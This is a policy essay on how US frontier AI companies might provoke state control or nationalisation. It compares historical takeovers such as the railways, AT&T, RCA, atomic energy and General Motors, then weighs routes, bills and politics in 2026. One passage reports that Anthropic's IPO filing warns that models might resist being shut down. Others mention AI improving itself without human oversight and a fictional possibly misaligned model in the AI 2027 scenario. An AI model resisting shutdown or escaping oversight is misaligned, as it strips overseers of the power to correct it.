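Congress authorised federal control of the telephone and telegraph companies in July 1918, in the last months of the war, as a strike threatened the telegraph service. The government took them over on 1 August. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who ran them, had wanted public ownership for years. He left AT&T's managers in place, and that October the government agreed by contract to cover the company's interest and usual dividends. State regulators objected when he raised rates, but in 1919 the Supreme Court upheld his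 power to set them. Federal control ended on 31 July 1919.

In 1921 Congress exempted telephone company mergers from antitrust law if the Commission approved them. By then AT&T had obtained much of what Vail wanted, and it remained the dominant telephone company until an antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984. Vail's campaign had made regulated monopoly respectable, but a wartime Congress and an official who already favoured the takeover brought it about.

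### RCA and the Navy

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) grew out of a failed attempt at public ownership. The Navy had controlled most American radio stations during the First World War and wanted to keep them, but Congress set the proposal aside in early 1919. At about the same time, General Electric was negotiating to sell its best long-distance transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company. Naval officers did not want a foreign company to dominate international radio, so in April they asked General Electric not to go ahead with the sale.

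General Electric set up RCA in October 1919, which took over Marconi's American business. RCA's charter limited foreign shareholdings to 20 per cent, required American directors and let a government representative attend board meetings. Over the next two years RCA reached licensing agreements with General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company, whose patents had blocked one another. The Navy got an American company that could build complete radio systems, and the government bought no shares in it.

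In RCA's case, the Navy moved first and the companies then combined, the reverse of the order that the consolidation theory predicts. The government did not take control later, either. Although the Navy had encouraged the partnership, the Justice Department sued RCA and its partners under antitrust law in 1930, and a settlement two years later made General Electric and Westinghouse give up their RCA shares.

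### Atomic energy starts as a state project

The United States had no atomic industry to nationalise when it began work on the bomb. Refugee scientists warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build one, and the government paid for research at universities. In 1942 the Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project, which had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war.

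Companies did much of the Manhattan Project's work under contract. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. Du Pont had been accused of profiteering from the First World War and did not want to become an atomic weapons company, so it accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs and left Hanford in 1946.

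The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime project into a legal monopoly. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over at the start of 1947 and owned the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that could make it. Contractors kept running the plants, with General Electric replacing Du Pont at Hanford. Inventors whose patents the Act cancelled could claim compensation. Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964, but nuclear weapons remained a state monopoly.

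The state built this monopoly from the start, so it is little evidence of whether companies can bring about a takeover. But it shows that the government can own the essential materials and plants while private organisations supply the managers and scientists.

### General Motors runs out of money

General Motors came under majority state ownership after asking for a loan. The heads of the three big American carmakers asked Congress for help in November 2008, when the financial crisis had made borrowing difficult and car sales had collapsed. The Senate blocked a rescue, but in December President George W. Bush lent General Motors $13.4 billion from money meant for banks.

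The loan gave the government a say in how General Motors would recover. In March 2009 President Barack Obama's administration rejected the company's restructuring plan and made its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. The company filed for bankruptcy on 1 June. In July a new company, about 61 per cent owned by the Treasury, bought the best parts of the business, and the old shareholders got nothing.

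The Treasury chose most of the first directors but said it would stay out of everyday decisions. It sold its last shares in December 2013, having put in about $49.5 billion and recovered about $39 billion. Another rescue, that of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has lasted longer. They came under federal control in September 2008 and were still under it more than 16 years later.

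### The five cases compared

| Case | Who moved first | Trigger | Form of control | Compensation | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917–20 | Government asked; companies combined | War and congestion | Federal operation, private ownership | Up to average income over three earlier years | Yes, after 26 months, with more regulation |
| AT&T, 1918–19 | Company sought regulation; government took control | War and a threatened strike | Federal operation, private ownership | Interest and usual dividends | Yes, after one year |
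| RCA, 1919 | Navy officers | Fear of foreign control | Private company with limits on foreigners | None needed, as the state took nothing | No takeover to reverse; antitrust settlement in 1932 |
| Atomic energy, from 1942 | Scientists, then the government | Fear of a German bomb | State ownership, private contractors | Fees for contractors; payment for cancelled patents | Partly, in 1954 and 1964 |
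| General Motors, 2008–13 | Company asked for a loan | Financial failure | Majority state ownership | Nothing for old shareholders | Yes, in 2013 |

Only AT&T and General Motors approached the government first, and neither asked for what it got. Vail wanted a protected private monopoly for AT&T, and General Motors wanted credit. Only General Motors' request led fairly directly to a state takeover. The railways' agreement in April 1917 did consolidate the industry, but the government had asked for it and already had the power to go further.

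How the government treated owners depended heavily on their bargaining position. The railways and AT&T were working businesses that the government needed immediately, and their owners got a steady income. General Motors would have collapsed without public money, so its shareholders had nothing to bargain with. In every case the government relied on private managers, even when it replaced the head of the company.

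### How much can five cases prove?

The state stepped in in all five cases, so they can't show how often consolidation leads to state control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 industries consolidated and the state took over 4 of them, while 160 did not consolidate and the state took over 16. The state took over 10 per cent of each group, so consolidation made no difference. But a historian who studied only the 4 consolidated industries that the state took over would find that consolidation came first every time.

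Several well-known cases ended differently. Standard Oil gained control of most American oil refining, and in 1911 the Supreme Court broke it up. From 1907 the head of U.S. Steel held dinners where he and his competitors discussed keeping prices steady, which led to an antitrust suit that the company eventually won. President Truman did seize steel mills in 1952, but because of a wage dispute. Fragmented industries have also come under state ownership. In 1947 Britain nationalised coal mines belonging to hundreds of companies and merged them afterwards.

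Even where consolidation did come before control, a third event may have caused both. In America, the war created the need for a joint railway system and gave Wilson a reason to take over. The British government took control of its railways as soon as it entered the war in August 1914, without waiting for a voluntary system to fail. By late 1917, Wilson said, the United States was the only great power in the war that had not assumed such control. The failure of the Railroads' War Board may therefore explain when the American takeover happened better than why it happened.

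The railway case still supports the narrower claim that companies trying to cooperate in an emergency can discover problems only a government can solve, such as compensating the losers or overriding antitrust law. If their efforts fail publicly, officials then have a reason to use powers they already hold. None of the five cases shows companies setting up a cartel on their own initiative and drawing the state into taking over the whole cartel.

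### Would an AI company be like a railway?

The railways combined to carry more freight, which was what the government wanted from them, whereas a pacing agreement would make AI companies produce less, or more slowly. Officials who took over a congested railway could measure their success by whether more trains arrived, but they would have no such simple measure if they took over AI development to make it safer.

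Freight customers inside the United States also had few alternatives to the railways. Foreign businesses that use an American AI model, however, can switch to a Chinese model or run an open one themselves if they don't trust the American government with their data. A takeover of AI companies could therefore drive away customers and reduce the companies' value in a way that the railway takeover did not.

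More than two million people worked on the railways, and most had skills that were useful mainly on a railway. If drivers resigned, the railway still had its track. A frontier AI company depends far more on a few hundred researchers, and other companies at home and abroad would hire them if they left. The Manhattan Project did bring such people together under state control, but it did so during a world war, and many of them believed in its purpose.

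A railway is also easier to return to its owners than an AI model. Under the 1918 Act, the government promised to return each line in good repair, though the two sides argued for years over whether it had done so. A government that returned model weights could keep a copy. And a model that was the best in the world when officials took it would be badly out of date 26 months later, so its owners would want payment for the progress they had missed as well as for the model.

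The railway formula would be useless for setting that payment because it is based on past income, while investors value AI companies for the profits they hope the companies will make later. A company that had lost $5 billion, $10 billion and $15 billion in the previous three years would have an average income of minus $10 billion, so the formula would give its owners nothing. The 1918 Act allowed the president to agree a different sum with a railway whose "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made its past earnings a plainly unfair guide. The owners of a company such as OpenAI would need a similar exception to be paid for most of its value, and they would have to negotiate the sum with the government from scratch.

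## How could AI companies set off their own nationalisation?

AI companies could set off a move to state control without asking the state to own them. Most plausibly, their warnings would alarm officials, who would then take more power than the companies meant to offer. A financial rescue looks less likely for now, but it would lead more directly to public ownership. The table sets out five routes.

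| Route | Who must agree | What the state gains | Where it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies jointly ask for binding control | Most of the leading companies, then Congress and the president | A veto over training and releases | Congress does nothing, or passes a law that leaves ownership alone |
| A voluntary agreement fails and the state enforces it | The companies at first, then only officials and perhaps Congress | Inspectors, compulsory tests and penalties | The state enforces the original terms and goes no further |
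| The leaders merge into one body | Boards, shareholders, and antitrust officials or Congress | One organisation to charter, supervise or absorb | The merged body stays private |
| A company in trouble trades ownership for rescue | Its board, usually its shareholders, and whoever controls the public money | Shares, possibly a majority | A private buyer steps in, or the state sells its shares later |
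| Warnings persuade officials that private control is intolerable | Officials, plus Congress for a full takeover | Anything from a reporting duty to seizure | Officials dismiss the warnings or settle for promises |

### Do the companies want an owner or a regulator?

No head of a frontier AI company has publicly asked the government to take over their company. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a powerful regulator. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), his plan would let officials halt the training or release of models above certain capability levels if they lacked adequate safeguards, even if officials had found no immediate danger. That power would give the government considerable functional control over Anthropic, but shareholders would still keep the profits, and managers would still choose the staff, products and prices.

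Sam Altman of OpenAI has offered something closer to the reverse, a little public ownership without much government control. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman was privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Senator Sanders published his plan for the public to own a 50% stake in the big AI companies. In April, Altman also proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a share of the gains from AI.

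Altman has also come closest to endorsing a state project. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he said it had long seemed to him that it might be better if the government built AGI. He added that he did not know, and that it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, though Futurism treats his remarks as a forecast of nationalisation. A month later he argued that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is "for no one to have the ring" (Euronews, 2026). A government project would conflict with that remedy, because the government would have the ring. He may think that a state monopoly would be better than a private one and worse than sharing the technology widely, but he has not asked for a state monopoly.

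Executives could not hand their companies to the state on their own. Selling a whole American company normally requires a shareholder vote, and directors who sell control of an ordinary company for cash must seek the best price they can reasonably get. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom because both are public benefit corporations. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* explains that the board of such a company decides for itself how much weight to give society's interests. The board could recommend a low offer from the government because it thought public control would be safer, but shareholders would still have to approve the sale. At OpenAI, they include a non-profit foundation with about a quarter of the stock. A small government stake would be much easier to arrange, since boards can often issue new shares without a shareholder vote.

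Anthropic's founders matter more than its outside investors. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as leaving the founders largely in charge through a special class of shares. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that chooses most of the directors.

Employees also have power because they can leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he returned within days. Many of them stood to make money from a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk. A state takeover would end such gains and might bring civil-service pay, so it could provoke a similar revolt. Some employees signed the July 2026 letter about the pressure against slowing down unilaterally, but people who want outside restraint may not want to work for the government.

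### A joint request for binding control

The leading companies would have to agree on the text of a bill, then lobby for it together, which antitrust law allows. Congress would then create an agency with power over training runs and releases. Whenever the agency refused permission, it would be making a decision that companies now make themselves.

The idea predates the current alarm. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that governments might set up a project for existing AI efforts to join, or that developers might agree to limit how much capability could grow each year. It also called for an international authority to inspect the most powerful systems.

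In late 2026 the companies still had not agreed on a common proposal. Portfolio reports that in one week the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division all called for tighter safeguards, but some favoured binding law, others shared technical standards or an international pact. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in National Review, reports that Amodei's proposals were received unenthusiastically outside Anthropic.

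If Congress did act, this route would probably end in regulation. An effective regulator would weaken the case for nationalisation, because officials who can already stop a dangerous training run gain little extra safety by buying the company planning it.

### Are they asking for safety or protection?

Critics of the joint request suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. In their view, the companies want to use the state's power to shut out competitors and don't intend to give up ownership.

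Rules can favour large companies. Zvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If complying with a new law cost every developer $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue on compliance, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half.

The American Conservative adds that a slowdown would let the leading companies cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken by a more aggressive rival. It suggests that the real target may be freely available models, which compete with Anthropic's paid ones. It also points out that METR, which evaluates the companies' models, gets part of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

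The magazine's best historical parallel is Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who promoted government-backed trade associations during the Great Depression to keep prices up. His ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration, under which industries wrote codes of "fair competition" that the government made binding. The owners kept their companies, and the state enforced their cartel. Swope's plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees, which the magazine compares to rules that apply only to "frontier" companies. But exempting small firms also makes a rule less likely to stifle them, at least until they grow.

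Defenders of the companies can point out that their leaders' fears about AI predate their wealth. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before he helped to found Anthropic. In 2023 OpenAI said that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. Asking for a government veto is also a risky way to protect market share, because officials can use it against the company that asked. Anthropic had already lost its two newest models to a government order for more than two weeks when Amodei made his latest proposals.

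Sincere fear and self-interest can also push the same person towards the same law. Some kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

- **Rules that hurt the company itself.** Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a much more capable model to build the next one would mainly restrain whoever was ahead. If Anthropic backs the rule while leading and still backs it after falling behind, safety is the better explanation. If its support changes with its position, protection is.
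- **Private lobbying.** A company that publicly asks for an exemption for small developers and privately works to remove it wants protection.
- **Restraint with nothing in return.** A company worried mainly about safety should accept tough rules even if Congress refuses an antitrust exemption and makes it easier for newcomers to enter.
- **Costs it accepts alone.** Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by itself. But Zvi says its prospectus presented most of the pacing plan as something to do only if the whole industry did it, and a company can end its own delay once it starts to hurt.

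So far the evidence fits a mixture of motives. The waiting period is hard to explain as a way of shutting out small competitors, while the antitrust waiver the companies requested could serve either a cartel or a safety campaign. If the critics are right about the motive, nationalisation becomes less likely, because the companies would accept the state's protection but fight state ownership.

### A voluntary agreement that fails

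Suppose the companies agree among themselves to slow down and one of them appears to cheat. The others threaten to return to full speed. Officials who had come to rely on the agreement then send inspectors and make its terms compulsory.

Disputes would soon arise if the companies adopted OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss some improvements, such as those from reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because the company calculates them with internal code. A company accused of crossing a limit could claim that the measurement was wrong, and no rival could disprove it. A government laboratory could settle such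 disputes by running the same test on every model, so even companies that dislike regulation might want the state to take on that role.

No pacing agreement exists yet, but the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September could set off a milder version of the same process. If an auditor found that one of the companies had ignored its promises on internal controls, the president could ask Congress to make the promises binding.

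Officials might then stop at enforcement, as they do with banks, which they inspect but don't own. They might also do nothing. In 1917 the government took over the railways after their voluntary arrangement failed, but Congress had given it that power the year before. No such law covers AI companies, and an administration that never wanted a slowdown could let the agreement collapse.

### A merger that the state charters or absorbs

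The leading companies might merge because they feared a race, or because one of them had pulled far ahead. They would need the government's permission, and officials could demand a state charter in return, with public directors and a veto over dangerous work. Nationalising one chartered company later would be simpler than taking over several independent ones.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This promise would be something like the first step towards nationalisation, because it is not limited to private projects and OpenAI could in principle have to help a government one.

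It is unclear whether the promise still holds. Euronews reported in April 2026 that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because its new principles did not repeat the commitment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before going further. But the old charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-August, so the company had not openly withdrawn the promise by then. Even if the clause stands, OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and the charter leaves the terms to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI's more recent statements make a merger seem less likely. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company as saying in November that it preferred an industry "in which many companies can succeed" to one with a single winner.

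*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of consolidation among American AI companies, has the government merge them. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the field. China steals one of its models, and a leaked memo then reveals that a newer one may be misaligned. The government puts officials on a joint committee to oversee the company. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

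In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and it remains a private company. The president would have to rely on an extremely broad reading of the Act. The scenario also depends on there being a clear leader to receive the chips, whereas the real American companies are usually within a few months of each other. Such evenly matched companies would struggle to agree on who should run the merged body, and Google's founders and Mark Zuckerberg have enough votes in their companies to refuse a merger.

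### Bostrom's private alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks AGI development could become more unified and more accountable without passing into state ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares on sale to people and governments worldwide. He takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. In the single-company version, the United States could waive antitrust law for "AGI Corp", help it buy its rivals and refuse licences to anyone else.

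The government could still block an unsafe product or halt development until the company met its standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom hopes that wealthy and powerful people everywhere would defend those promises because they owned shares. Foreign rivals would have somewhat less reason to race against the company because they could buy a share of its profits and votes, perhaps up to 20 per cent for each country.

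He also suggests physical protection. AGI Corp could spread its data centres across several countries, and foreign governments could use cryptographic keys to send regular signals to data centres in the United States. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed at least four signals to keep running, at least six countries would have to withhold their signals to stop them.

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than an American takeover, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live elsewhere. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans owned AGI in equal shares and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the world's shareholdings are also very unequal, but slightly less so, with a coefficient of 0.90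 to 0.92.

That comparison describes who gets the money better than who holds the power. In Bostrom's example, all shares have equal claims on profits, but the three classes carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If AGI Corp issued 900, 90 and 10 shares of these classes respectively, the holders of the 10 shares with the most votes would receive 1 per cent of the profits and cast about 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom wants votes to be widely spread too, but he would let founders hold the most powerful shares.

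The promise not to nationalise is the weakest part of the plan, because a later Congress could repeal it. Congress would be most tempted to do so once the company had become very valuable or essential to defence. Bostrom acknowledges that AGI companies may be easier political targets than arms manufacturers, because they could make huge profits while employing few people and destroying other people's jobs. The foreign keys he proposes might also provoke the seizure they are meant to deter, since few presidents would let other countries switch off a vital American industry.

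Bostrom sees his model partly as a reason to resist nationalisation, because publicly traded AI companies already resemble the model. Anthropic's listing in November moved the industry a little closer to it. But the version with a single company, AGI Corp, could end in state control, because AGI Corp would depend on the government for its monopoly. Bostrom accepts that this version might grow into a public-private partnership or a form of soft nationalisation.

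### Ownership in exchange for rescue

A company that had run out of money and willing investors could ask for a public loan or investment, and the government could demand shares in return, as it did with General Motors. The board would have little choice if the alternative was bankruptcy.

Some of the companies lose a great deal of money. Lichtenberg cites reports that OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. He sees President Trump's talk of a "partnership" with AI companies as a possible bailout in disguise. It would be a bailout if the government bought new shares, which would give the company cash, but not if OpenAI gave the government a 5 per cent stake, which would bring it only goodwill.

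Anthropic's finances are much stronger. Zvi calculates that it had $131 billion in hand before its listing and was bringing in more cash than it spent. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The listing raised another $81 billion, so its cash would cover roughly a quarter of those commitments. The rest has to come from growth or new investors. If demand stopped growing, Anthropic could be in trouble fairly soon, even though it looked rich in November.

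A large technology company, rather than the state, could rescue a failing AI laboratory by buying it for its staff and data centres, and antitrust law is more lenient when the target would otherwise collapse. The government might also let the laboratory fail, particularly if other companies sold similar models. That would be harder if the armed forces relied on it, which is why The American Conservative warns that today's leading AI companies could become "too big to fail".

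### When warnings work too well

Companies that want regulation have to persuade officials that AI is dangerous. Officials may agree but reject regulation, concluding that no private company should control something so powerful. They could then pursue nationalisation without the companies' consent.

Alex Karp has warned of something similar, though he blames boasting more than safety warnings. He runs Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In March he told a technology conference that companies which threatened white-collar jobs and snubbed the military were inviting nationalisation. In June he said of his calls with other technology leaders, "I've been telling them for six months we're going to be nationalized". He also criticised companies that credit AI for redundancies they would have made anyway.

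Karp's advice suits his business, because the military he wants the industry to work with buys his software, but he has a point about jobs. In the first week of June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight. That same week, Sanders proposed public ownership and Trump spoke of government stakes, but both talked mainly about sharing the wealth. Economic resentment may therefore build more support for state ownership than fear of catastrophe does, though dividends can satisfy it without officials running anything.

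The journalist Ackerman has shown how easily a safety proposal can become an argument for nationalisation. Anthropic suggested that regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Ackerman presented this as the company's view that a model should be free to harm up to 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for government intervention doesn't make smaller disasters acceptable, and a 2025 California law uses the same figure to define catastrophic risk. But a politician could easily repeat Ackerman's version, and Anthropic would need a longer explanation to answer it.

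A listed company can't stop issuing warnings, because American securities law requires it to tell investors about serious risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. Zvi thought the filing played down the danger, but a supporter of nationalisation could still quote it.

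The June restriction on Fable 5 came close to this pattern. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for trusted partners, which gave officials a reason to take weak safeguards on the public version seriously. They then used a power that Anthropic had not asked for, but settled for promises within weeks.

### Which routes are most plausible?

For functional control, the order from most to least plausible is:

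1. **Warnings.** Officials can act without the companies' consent, and they have probably done so once already. Another serious incident could set them off at any time.
2. **A joint request.** Amodei has made the request and others support parts of it, but the companies disagree on the terms and Congress has to pass a law.
3. **A failed agreement.** Failure would be easy enough to imagine. But the companies would first need a real agreement to slow down, which antitrust law discourages, and then officials who wanted to save it.
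4. **A rescue.** The richest companies have plenty of cash or profitable parent businesses, so the government would probably acquire control of one weak company and not the whole industry.
5. **A merger.** It needs the consent of rival founders, their shareholders and the government, and OpenAI has said that it prefers competition.

Formal nationalisation is less plausible by every route, and the routes rank differently. A rescue is the most plausible because the company would be offering ownership at a low price and its shareholders would have little left to defend. Warnings come second because only a frightening event is likely to persuade Congress to buy a healthy company. A merger comes third because it is unlikely to happen, though it would give the state a single body to absorb. A failed agreement and a joint request come last because both lead naturally to a regulator.

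The routes could also combine. A serious accident might alarm officials and scare away a company's customers and investors, leaving the company in need of a rescue just when the government most wanted control of its models.

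## Would the US government choose nationalisation?

Under present politics, the US government probably would not choose formal nationalisation. President Trump likes the idea of the public owning shares in AI companies but dislikes rules that might slow them down. Most congressional Republicans who have commented on the share idea oppose it. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, are mostly drafting safety rules, and the most worried of them want to ban superintelligence, which would leave a state project with little to build. A severe crisis could change this, but in most crises officials could get what they needed more cheaply than by buying or seizing a company.

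### Four policies with different supporters

Someone who wants the state to do more about AI may want any of four things, and many supporters of one reject another.

| Policy | Prominent supporters | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Binding safety rules | Dario Amodei, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, many Democrats | Amodei opposes a general pause; Hawley dislikes government ownership |
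| A ban on superintelligence | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representatives Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari | Casar thinks that slowing down, as Amodei proposes, is not enough |
| Public shares | Trump, Sanders, Sam Altman | Sanders wants half of each company; Altman has discussed 5 per cent |
| Seizure | The journalist Spencer Ackerman | He would pay the owners nothing |

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a tax equal to half the shares of AI and advanced robotics companies with gross receipts above $200 million, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* Another of his bills would forbid those companies from building superintelligence. The two bills are compatible, because a public fund could still profit from today's models. But the ban would lower the value of the shares, which would give the fund's managers a financial reason to want it lifted.

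### The president and his advisers

NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea* reports that Altman gave Trump the idea of a government stake as a way to calm public anger about AI. Trump's advisers then discussed what to do with the money. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Neither plan concerned who would decide what the companies build. Most of the industry apart from OpenAI disliked the idea. Trump's promised meeting with AI executives had not yet happened.

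Some of Trump's allies oppose even this much. Stephen Moore, an outside adviser to the White House, called government shareholding "the reverse of privatization". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, argued in Townhall that September's voluntary accord was the right response to the summer's incidents. He wants a second accord, requiring no new agency, in which companies would promise to use at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and researchers.

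In March the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI companies over content for partisan reasons, according to *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Only weeks earlier, the Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on its terms.

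Trump's dislike of regulation therefore does not reliably predict how he would treat a particular company. His administration has been willing to target individual firms with orders and deals, and it could go on to take a shareholding or impose another emergency restriction. He is much less likely to take over an industry that he believes drives the stock market.

### The defence and intelligence agencies

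Defence and intelligence officials have the strongest practical reasons to want control of frontier models, but they mainly want to use them. The Cairo Review describes a government that wants the best models inside its own secure systems, on terms it can shape. Reports in June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, one of the most capable hacking models in the world, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If the reports are right, the agency was using the model even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had barred Anthropic's products from its contracts three months earlier.

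Owning the company would have given the Pentagon little more, and the Pentagon would have had to pay for the company's staff and chips out of the defence budget. It also benefits from having several suppliers, since it can turn to another when one refuses its terms. The Cairo Review predicts that the leading laboratories will end up like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis.

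### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, but they can't easily claim that voters asked them to take over AI companies. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributes the Senate result to frustration with Trump, and The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) lists the cost of living, the war with Iran and the direction of the country as the main issues.

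Democrats also lack the votes to do it alone. The day after the election, they and their allies had 54 Senate seats, with two races undecided, and CNN projected that they would win more than 250 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least six Republicans if they won neither undecided race. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 13 Republican senators and, with 250 House seats, 40 Republican representatives.

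Democrats could try to pass the tax in Sanders's plan through the budget reconciliation procedure, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules would probably exclude the parts that give the government votes and board seats, because they are not mainly about money. Trump could still veto whatever was left.

Few Republicans in Congress would support government shares in AI companies. In June at least a dozen Republican offices in the House and Senate told NOTUS that they opposed the idea, and one aide predicted near-unanimous opposition. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology, said the government should not hold shares in any private company. Mike Rounds worried that the government would tie itself to one company and then find that another had a better product, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Bernie Moreno wanted more details before deciding,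 but called the Intel deal "brilliant".

Republican Warren Davidson's bill to renew the Defense Production Act is a notable exception to the party's dislike of shareholding. As introduced, it would have written into law the president's practice of taking stakes in companies, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026). Some Republicans may object to public shares when Sanders proposes them but not when their own president negotiates them.

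Democrats agree more about regulation than about ownership. The Associated Press lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill, and some senators want a special AI committee. Republicans have drafted rules too, such as Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would have the federal government oversee how companies develop and deploy frontier models.

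Many Democrats would also rather leave an AI company with its present owners than nationalise it while Trump is president, because a state-owned company would answer to his administration until January 2029. Republicans would have the same worry about a Democratic successor. An independent agency might reassure both parties, but the president would still appoint its leaders.

### What the bills say

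Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", and to consider nationalisation as one option. The bill's phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" is often associated with Marsha Blackburn's later draft.

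The bill does not let anyone seize a company. Hawley said in June that he was "not a huge fan of the government owning industry". He was open to a sovereign wealth fund but would prefer to break up the big technology companies, roughly the opposite of merging them into a single project. The clause is best read as an order to prepare for an emergency. But its condition might already hold, since Common Dreams reports that Meta's head of AI wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving".

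Other parts of the bill would change more in practice. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and a later takeover would be easier because officials would already have a copy of the weights. Developers also could not release a model unless they took part in the programme. This ban would be a greater threat than the minimum fine of $1 million a day, which is about 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

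The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action by June 2026.

Senator Marsha Blackburn published her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a discussion draft, a stage before formal introduction. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she released it on 18 March 2026, while she was running for governor of Tennessee and working with the White House on the text. Section 603 of the nearly 300-page draft from her Senate office would create a programme with the same name as Hawley and Blumenthal's. FAI says the draft directs the Energy Department to study nationalising AI companies. FAI objects more strongly to the compulsory transfer of weights, partly because hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014.

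*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban the technology instead of nationalising it. It would also pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place, and people who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The pause would apply to every system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, and companies could not modify such models while it lasted. These details come from a hostile column, Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026). Heffernan adds that the bill had 12 House co-sponsors in November, all Democrats, and had received no hearing or vote.

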